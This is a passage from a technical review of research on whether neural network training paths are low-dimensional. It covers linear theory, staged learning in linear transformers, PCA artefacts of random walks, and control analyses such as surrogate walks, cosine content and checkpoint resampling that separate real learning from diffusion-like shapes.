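Sloppier data make this decline slower, which seems to contradict the explanation. With perfectly isotropic data, the error shrinks at the same rate in every direction, so the shared path is a straight line with a single dimension. A sloppy spectrum bends the path because the error vanishes in some directions long before it does in others. This may also help explain why the students in the *PNAS* study had low-dimensional paths on isotropic data, although they were nonlinear networks.

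With sloppy data, the differences between runs are confined mostly to the dominant directions, because those are the directions along which random initial weights change the predictions most. The tail of the spectrum therefore starts out small, but it grows with training time because slow directions contribute for longer. After T steps, about ln(2Tα)/c directions have reached their full contribution. For c = 0.5 and α close to 1, this is about 11 directions after 100 steps and 20 after 10,000.

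The theory therefore predicts few dimensions when the initial weights are small compared with the true ones, and generally more when training is longer or the starting points are more widely spread. In the calculations, when σ\*/σ_w is above about 9, fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance across a continuous region of settings. The noise of stochastic gradient descent adds a term proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling both leaves this term unchanged but halves the relative contribution of the initial weights, so keeping the same dimension would require twice the initial variance. Researchers could test this prediction on real networks.

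Mao and colleagues extend the result to kernel machines, which are nonlinear but whose errors follow the same equation with a different K. Combining paths from several kernels makes the bound on the spectrum decline more slowly, and the combined paths stay low-dimensional only if every kernel has a steep spectrum. They suggest that the different architectures in the *PNAS* study must behave like kernels with steep spectra.

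#### How far does the theory carry over?

The case for applying this to deep networks rests on a comparison of their paths with those of linear models trained on CIFAR-10. Coordinates computed from only the linear models describe the full set of linear and nonlinear models almost as well as coordinates computed from the full set. However, the full set includes the linear models that defined the coordinates, so the nonlinear models alone are a fairer test, and the fit for them is worse. The linear models also don't fit the training data perfectly.

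The theory also doesn't reproduce the quick merging of the students on sloppy data. In the linear model, the squared distance between two runs shrinks at the same average rate as their squared distance from the truth, so runs don't merge long before they reach the truth. The quick merging must depend on something that linear regression leaves out.

The two papers also conflict on whether networks with unusual starts have low-dimensional paths. The 2025 paper cites the random-label experiments, among others, as showing that they do not, while the *PNAS* study describes the same paths as effectively low-dimensional. One paper uses the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance, and the other uses explained stress. The simplified case shows how far such measures can diverge. Neither paper reports both measures for these runs, so the disagreement is unresolved.

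Mao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the low dimension comes from the task and not from any lack of flexibility in the networks. They are convincing that inflexibility isn't the cause, because networks can fit random labels. But attributing the low dimension to the task is too simple even by their own theory, in which initial weights and training time also matter. How the data is presented during training matters too. Ramesh and colleagues used the same images but trained on two CIFAR-10 classes at a time, and the explained stress was much lower.

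### Learning in separate stages

In linear regression, every direction begins to improve at the first step, but networks often seem to learn in stages. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) shows how the statistics of the data can produce these stages. The paper studies a transformer with one layer and one attention head, without the usual nonlinearity. The transformer's task is to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input.

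Each principal direction k of the inputs has its own strength a_k, the product of two weights, which grows according to

$$\tau_k\frac{da_k}{dt}=2a_k\left(1-a_k s_k^\infty\right),\qquad \tau_k=\frac{1}{\eta P s_k^2}.$$

Here s_k is the variance of the inputs along the direction, η is the learning rate, P is the number of training tasks and 1/s_k^∞ is the final strength. Growth is proportional to the current strength a_k, so a direction that starts weak hardly changes at first, then strengthens quickly and levels off. The loss plateaus while the next direction is still weak and drops sharply when that direction strengthens.

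The time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so a direction with half the variance of another takes about four times as long. The initial strength matters much less, because the time depends on it only logarithmically. For a final strength of 1, reducing the initial strength from 0.001 to 0.0001 increases the time by only a third. If the variances differ enough, runs with different random starts will learn the directions in the same order.

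This gives a mechanism for a shared order, but only under strong assumptions. Mainali and Teixeira assume that every task's linear rule has the same principal directions as the inputs, so that the directions do not interfere with one another. They also assume a long prompt and a small learning rate. They hypothesise that the separation of timescales carries over to nonlinear transformers, and report that one trained on modular arithmetic has a loss curve with a qualitatively similar shape.

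They also find that the difference between the summed squares of two sets of weights stays constant throughout training, and relate this to low-dimensional learning. A single such constraint removes only one dimension from weight space, so it can't explain a manifold with a few dimensions out of thousands.

### Why the weights can be different

None of these explanations implies that the weights also move in few dimensions. In linear regression with 50 examples and 100 weights, gradient descent can change the weights only in the 50 directions that affect the predictions. The initial weights' components in the other 50 directions never change, so two runs can end with identical predictions but different weights. In deep networks, swapping hidden units also changes the weights without changing the predictions.

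The reverse inference also fails, because the weights can stay in a low-dimensional subspace while the predictions don't. For example, if a model has one weight w and its predictions for three inputs are w, w² and w³, the weight moves along a line, but the predictions trace a curve that doesn't fit in any plane. Mao and colleagues explain that, in general, this can happen because the directions in which a small change in the weights moves the predictions can rotate during training.

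Earlier studies found that the weights of a single run stay close to a low-dimensional subspace. This is compatible with the *PNAS* result that weights from different random starts do not share such a subspace, because each run can have its own. A low-dimensional picture of one run's weights is therefore no reason to expect another run to appear in the same place.

### Is the optimisation problem itself low-dimensional?

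The *PNAS* study suggests in its significance statement that optimisation in deep learning is "inherently low-dimensional", and in its discussion that training might be computationally much simpler than existing theory implies. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a few coordinates describe much of what happens when networks train successfully from ordinary initialisations on natural images. In the linear theory, even this depends on the size of the initial weights and the length of training, so low dimensionality is not a general property of optimisation.

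The coordinates also become available only after the runs have finished. An optimiser has to find weights, and even knowing the correct labels and the typical path towards them doesn't reveal which weights would produce the next predictions on that path. Showing that the low dimension makes training easier would require using it, for example by computing a few coordinates from some runs, guiding a new network's predictions along the average path, and measuring whether it reaches the same test error with less computation.

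## Which shapes would appear even if nothing were being learned?

A random walk also looks low-dimensional under PCA, and its projection has smooth arcs and clear turning points. Successive training checkpoints differ by small steps, like successive positions of a random walk, so some of the structure in a plot of training comes from the small steps alone. The mathematics of random walks shows how large this effect is and which of the earlier results exceed it.

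### PCA of a random walk

In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so each step of a random walk goes in a new direction. A small example has four checkpoints and three weights, with a different weight rising by 1 at each step: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). This path follows three edges of a cube. PCA places the checkpoints as follows:

| Checkpoint | First component | Second component |
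|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The two components account for 68% and 20% of the variance. No weight ever returns to an earlier value, but in the plot the second coordinate drops and then returns to where it started, as if the network had learned something and later lost it.

In a longer walk with steps of length 1 at right angles, the squared distance between checkpoints s and t is |s − t|. Classical MDS turns a table of these distances into cosine waves. For n checkpoints, the k-th component is

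$$p_k(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)}.$$

When the number of steps n is large, λ_k is close to n²/(π²k²) and the eigenvalues sum to about n²/6. Component k therefore explains a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first twelve components together explain 95%. These percentages are nearly the same for a walk of a thousand steps as for one of a million.

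The first component is half a cosine wave, so it runs steadily from one end to the other. The second is a full wave. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve, and plotting it against the second gives a loop with two crossing tails, like a simple drawing of a fish. Curves that plot one wave against another are called Lissajous curves.

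Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived these results for networks in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018). They divide by the walk's variance before centring, which would make the shares add up to only a third, and then rescale them to add up to 1. The final formula is correct and closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. It holds for any random steps with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step resemble the last, changes the shares only in short walks.

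Biophysicists knew the effect earlier. Carroll and colleagues credit Berk Hess with proving it for continuous paths in a 2000 paper on proteins. In *ED analysis*, Hess (2004) answered a simulation software user's question about a semicircle in a protein plot by explaining that random diffusion produces half a cosine and a full cosine as the first two components.

Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that the waves also appear in neural recordings. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on his paper, notes that the data need only be smooth in time or space to produce them. The ordered variable can also be something other than time, such as a network's layers. The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* describes a nearly misinterpreted result in which one component grew with layer depth while another peaked in the middle layers and fell back. A later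 test showed that PCA on a random walk gives the same picture.

### How closely do real runs resemble random walks?

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with two real models, a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps (29% validation accuracy) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps (71%). They recorded the weights at every step during stretches at the beginning, middle and end of training, and at wider intervals throughout. The ResNet has about 25 million weights, so they projected them onto 30,000 random directions before applying PCA.

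For the ResNet, the variances of the components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component's variance was much larger, particularly at the end of training. A random walk with drift, meaning a constant push in one direction, has this pattern because the first component picks up the drift and the others behave as they would in an ordinary walk. Plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, apart from a slight outward turn at the ends of the parabola.

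At first, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk. By the middle of training, the variances of its components had evened out, except for the first, as they do in a random walk that a force pulls back towards a minimum. In many dimensions, such a walk practically never reaches the minimum. If the pull at each step is a thousandth of the distance to the minimum, the walk moves away for about 500 steps, then wanders over a sphere around the minimum with a radius of about 22 step lengths. Its direction from the minimum keeps changing while its distance stays about the same, so describing its later positions takes more components.

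A classifier with 71% accuracy on a thousand classes has clearly learned something, so the resemblance means that PCA plots of weights show little about learning, even when a network has learned a lot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein judged the shapes of the plots by eye, but they also compared the variances with a prediction.

*Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) finds a clearer difference between training and random walks without using PCA. It compares the directions from the starting point to different checkpoints. In a random walk with equal steps, the cosine of the angle between the directions at steps s and t, where s is earlier, is √(s/t), which gives 0.5 for steps 100 and 400. On a straight path it is always 1. ResNet-50 runs with various momentum and weight decay settings kept a much more consistent direction than random walks did, including walks whose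 steps shrank to mimic the training schedule. This supports the drift that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein inferred from the large first component. Drift doesn't prove learning, though, because weight decay alone would move the weights steadily towards zero.

Researchers also need to check which kind of PCA produced a percentage. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) measures positions from the starting weights instead of from the average, to preserve the direction of travel, and describes a path of 51 checkpoints as overwhelmingly one-dimensional. With this method, the first component of a pure random walk accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the total, compared with 61% in ordinary PCA. A figure is therefore notable only if it is well above 81%.

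### Can diffusion explain the shared manifold?

For one long random walk, the squared eigenvalues used to calculate explained stress are proportional to 1, 1/16, 1/81 and so on. The first three make up 99.3% of the sum, so the explained stress in three dimensions is 1 − √0.007, or about 92%. An explained stress of 90% in three dimensions therefore wouldn't distinguish a single training run from a random walk.

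When many runs are embedded together, the top component accounts for a smaller share of the variance. Suppose R random walks start at the same point and each moves in its own directions. Measured from the start, the largest component of each walk accounts for 81% of that walk's variance, and each walk contributes 1/R of the total. The top component of the joint embedding therefore accounts for about 0.81/R of the total variance. More exactly, after centring, the share for two or more walks is 24/(π²(3R − 2)). The table applies this formula to the numbers of runs in three of the studies.

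| Independent walks | Variance in top component | Explained stress of three coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 92% |
| 13 | 6.6% | 13% |
| 24 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| 2,296 | 0.04% | 0.06% |

Mao and colleagues found an explained stress of 84% for the 13 ImageNet runs and 76% for the 2,296 CIFAR-10 runs, both on training images. The second figure is more than a thousand times what independent diffusion would give, so undirected diffusion can't account for the shared manifold.

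The calculation assumes that all the walks have the same number of checkpoints and equal steps, and that squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. InPCA uses the Bhattacharyya distance in place of squared distance, so that distance would have to grow in the same way. The most doubtful assumption is that each walk has its own directions, since in Mao and colleagues' linear theory the predictions of different runs vary mostly along the same few directions. The real baseline for predictions is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, but it would have to be far higher to matter. Shared endpoints remain a more serious alternative explanation, because runs that learn the same images in random orders already have an explained stress of 88%.

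The calculation does match what Mao and colleagues found for the weights, where the top components' share of the variance fell in proportion to the number of seeds.

The percentage of variance a plot captures should be compared with what random walks would give for the same number of runs. A two-dimensional plot of one random walk captures 76%. The plot in Carroll and colleagues' study captures only 27.5%, but it combines 24 runs from the same initial weights, and independent walks would give about 7%, so its 27.5% is better evidence of shared structure than 76% from a single run.

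### What does a turning point mean?

The parabola turns in the middle of the walk, where nothing in particular happens. This matters for Carroll and colleagues, who relied on turning points in their plot of transformers trained to infer linear rules from examples. They varied the number of different rules between runs. With an intermediate number, the models first approached ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules, and later specialised in the rules they had trained on. The models' paths in the plot bend towards the point for ridge regression and then away from it.

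Carroll and colleagues warn that a turning point of this kind may not reflect anything meaningful in the data and should have independent support. For that support, they use the models' loss on sequences with new rules. In the intermediate runs, this loss falls and then rises, and it is lowest at the turning point of the second component. The step at which it is lowest also varies, from 2,570 for the model trained on 16 rules to 14,700 for the one trained on 128.

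This is good evidence because PCA can't make a loss rise. The loss also comes from different inputs, since the PCA used only sequences from one rule that every model had trained on. A fixed artefact of the recording schedule would also tend to put the turning point at the same step in every run.

Joint PCA of independent walks wouldn't produce these turning points. With 24 walks, each of the first 23 components changes steadily in one direction within every walk. The warning still applies to joint PCA of real runs because they share part of their path, and a smooth shared path can bend in the plot just as a single walk does.

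#### The spacing of checkpoints

The position of a turning point also depends on when the checkpoints were saved. Carroll and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps and kept 2,203 checkpoints, saving one every 100 steps and others at logarithmic intervals, which lengthen during training. When they repeated the PCA with only the logarithmic checkpoints, the result was similar to the original, but with only the evenly spaced ones it changed enough that they suggested other kinds of variation dominate.

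Spacing has this effect because a stretch with many checkpoints has more influence on the axes. In a random walk of 150,000 steps with evenly spaced checkpoints, the second component turns at step 75,000. With logarithmically spaced checkpoints from step 1 onwards, half of the checkpoints come before step 388, and the turning point of the same walk moves to about step 33,000. The step at which a path turns therefore depends partly on the saving schedule, even if the turn reflects a real change.

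#### The same change at different times

Arcs can also appear when learning is real but has no intermediate stage. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains this with neurons that all have the same response z(t), but at slightly different times. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, then

$$y_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

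The shifts add a second component that follows z′(t), the rate at which the response changes.

The same could happen in a training run if the predictions for many inputs improve along the same S-shaped curve, some a little earlier than others. The first component would follow the S-curve, and the second would rise to a peak where the curve is steepest and then fall. A plot of the two would show an arc with a turning point halfway through learning. A reader might take the turning point for a temporary solution that the network later abandoned, even though every prediction improved steadily. Comparing the plot with random walks wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random walks don't include this kind of coordinated change.

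### Controls that separate the explanations

#### Random surrogates

The most direct control is to generate artificial paths without learning and analyse them in the same way. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) does this for optimisation paths from compressing text tokens for language models. It keeps the sizes of the real steps but shuffles their order and gives each one a random direction. It then counts the components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

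| Language model | Real paths | Surrogate walks |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million weights | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| 360 million weights | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| 8 billion weights | 82.8 | 51.3 |

The paths for the two smaller models need only slightly fewer components than the surrogates, so a random walk would produce most of their apparent simplicity. The path for the largest model needs 1.6 times as many components as its surrogates, possibly because it keeps turning back, like a walk around a minimum. These paths are not training runs of whole networks, but the same control would work for those too.

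Shuffling the steps also removes any slowing down, so if the real steps shrink over time, the surrogates differ from the real path in both direction and pace. Keeping the step sizes in their original order would test direction alone. M-PHATE has no simple formula like the one for PCA, so surrogates are the only way to obtain a baseline for it.

*Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* uses surrogates that preserve the smoothness of each recorded series instead of its step size. It shuffles each series, then adjusts it repeatedly until it has the original values and frequencies but random timing, which removes the coordination between series. The study then compares the real components with those from 500 surrogate datasets, where any coordination is due to chance. For training runs, this would test whether different weights or predictions change together.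 The method suits recordings that fluctuate around a constant level better than weights that drift away from their starting values, so one would first have to remove the overall trend.

#### Cosine content

Biophysicists measure how closely a component resembles the wave expected from diffusion. For component k of a path of length T, the cosine content is

$$c_k=\frac{2}{T}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^T \cos(\pi kt/T)\,p_k(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^T p_k(t)^2\,dt}.$$

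A component's cosine content is 1 if it is a perfect cosine and 0 if it has nothing in common with one. Schultze (2021) calls this measure a very powerful criterion for whether a protein simulation has converged, and extends the comparison with random walks to a related method that uses time-lagged correlations.

Cosine content is not very informative for the first component of a training run. A network that moves in a straight line at constant speed has a first component with a cosine content of 96/π⁴, or 0.986, so the measure hardly distinguishes steady progress from diffusion. The second component is more useful because a straight path has no second component, but a high value there still means only that diffusion could have produced the shape. Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, therefore applied a separate test, based on the statistics of random matrices,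 to protein simulations designed to have high cosine content.

The order of the waves is another check, because artefacts of smoothness put the slowest wave first and faster ones later. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) looked for this order in the internal representations of proton numbers in a network trained on properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components separate even numbers from odd ones. This is the fastest alternation possible, so smoothness along the number line would not put it first.

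#### Repeated seeds and resampled checkpoints

Repeating a run with new seeds is useful only if the runs share an embedding. Ten independent random walks embedded separately give ten nearly identical parabolas, which a researcher could easily mistake for replication. One can instead compute the axes from one run and project another run onto them. Three axes from one random walk in 30,000 dimensions would capture only about 0.01% of the variance of an independent walk. If the axes from one training run capture much more of another run's variance than that, the runs have directions in common, though these could still come from a shared start and finish.

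Resampling the checkpoints takes almost no extra work if enough of them were saved. One can rebuild the embedding with checkpoints spaced evenly in training steps, in the logarithm of the steps, and in distance travelled. A feature that appears in all three embeddings doesn't depend on the saving schedule. Spacing by distance also reduces the crowding of late checkpoints that occurs as the trajectory slows down.

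#### An independent measure

None of these controls shows what a turning point means for the network. Finding that out requires a measurement made without the embedding, such as the loss on new rules in Carroll and colleagues' study or a test for a particular internal circuit. Any agreement between that measurement and the embedding must also be compared with a baseline, because any two smooth curves with a trend tend to correlate.

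*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) provides a test against chance for comparing two training runs. It divides the runs' curves into short windows, removes the trend within each window and calculates the correlation between the curves. It then shifts one curve in time by a random amount, wrapping values from the end back to the beginning, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating the shift 250 times gives the range of correlations to expect from curves that are equally smooth but not meaningfully aligned. The same test could compare a component with a loss curve. It would be more convincing with several runs whose turning points fall at different times, since a chance match would have to recur in each run.
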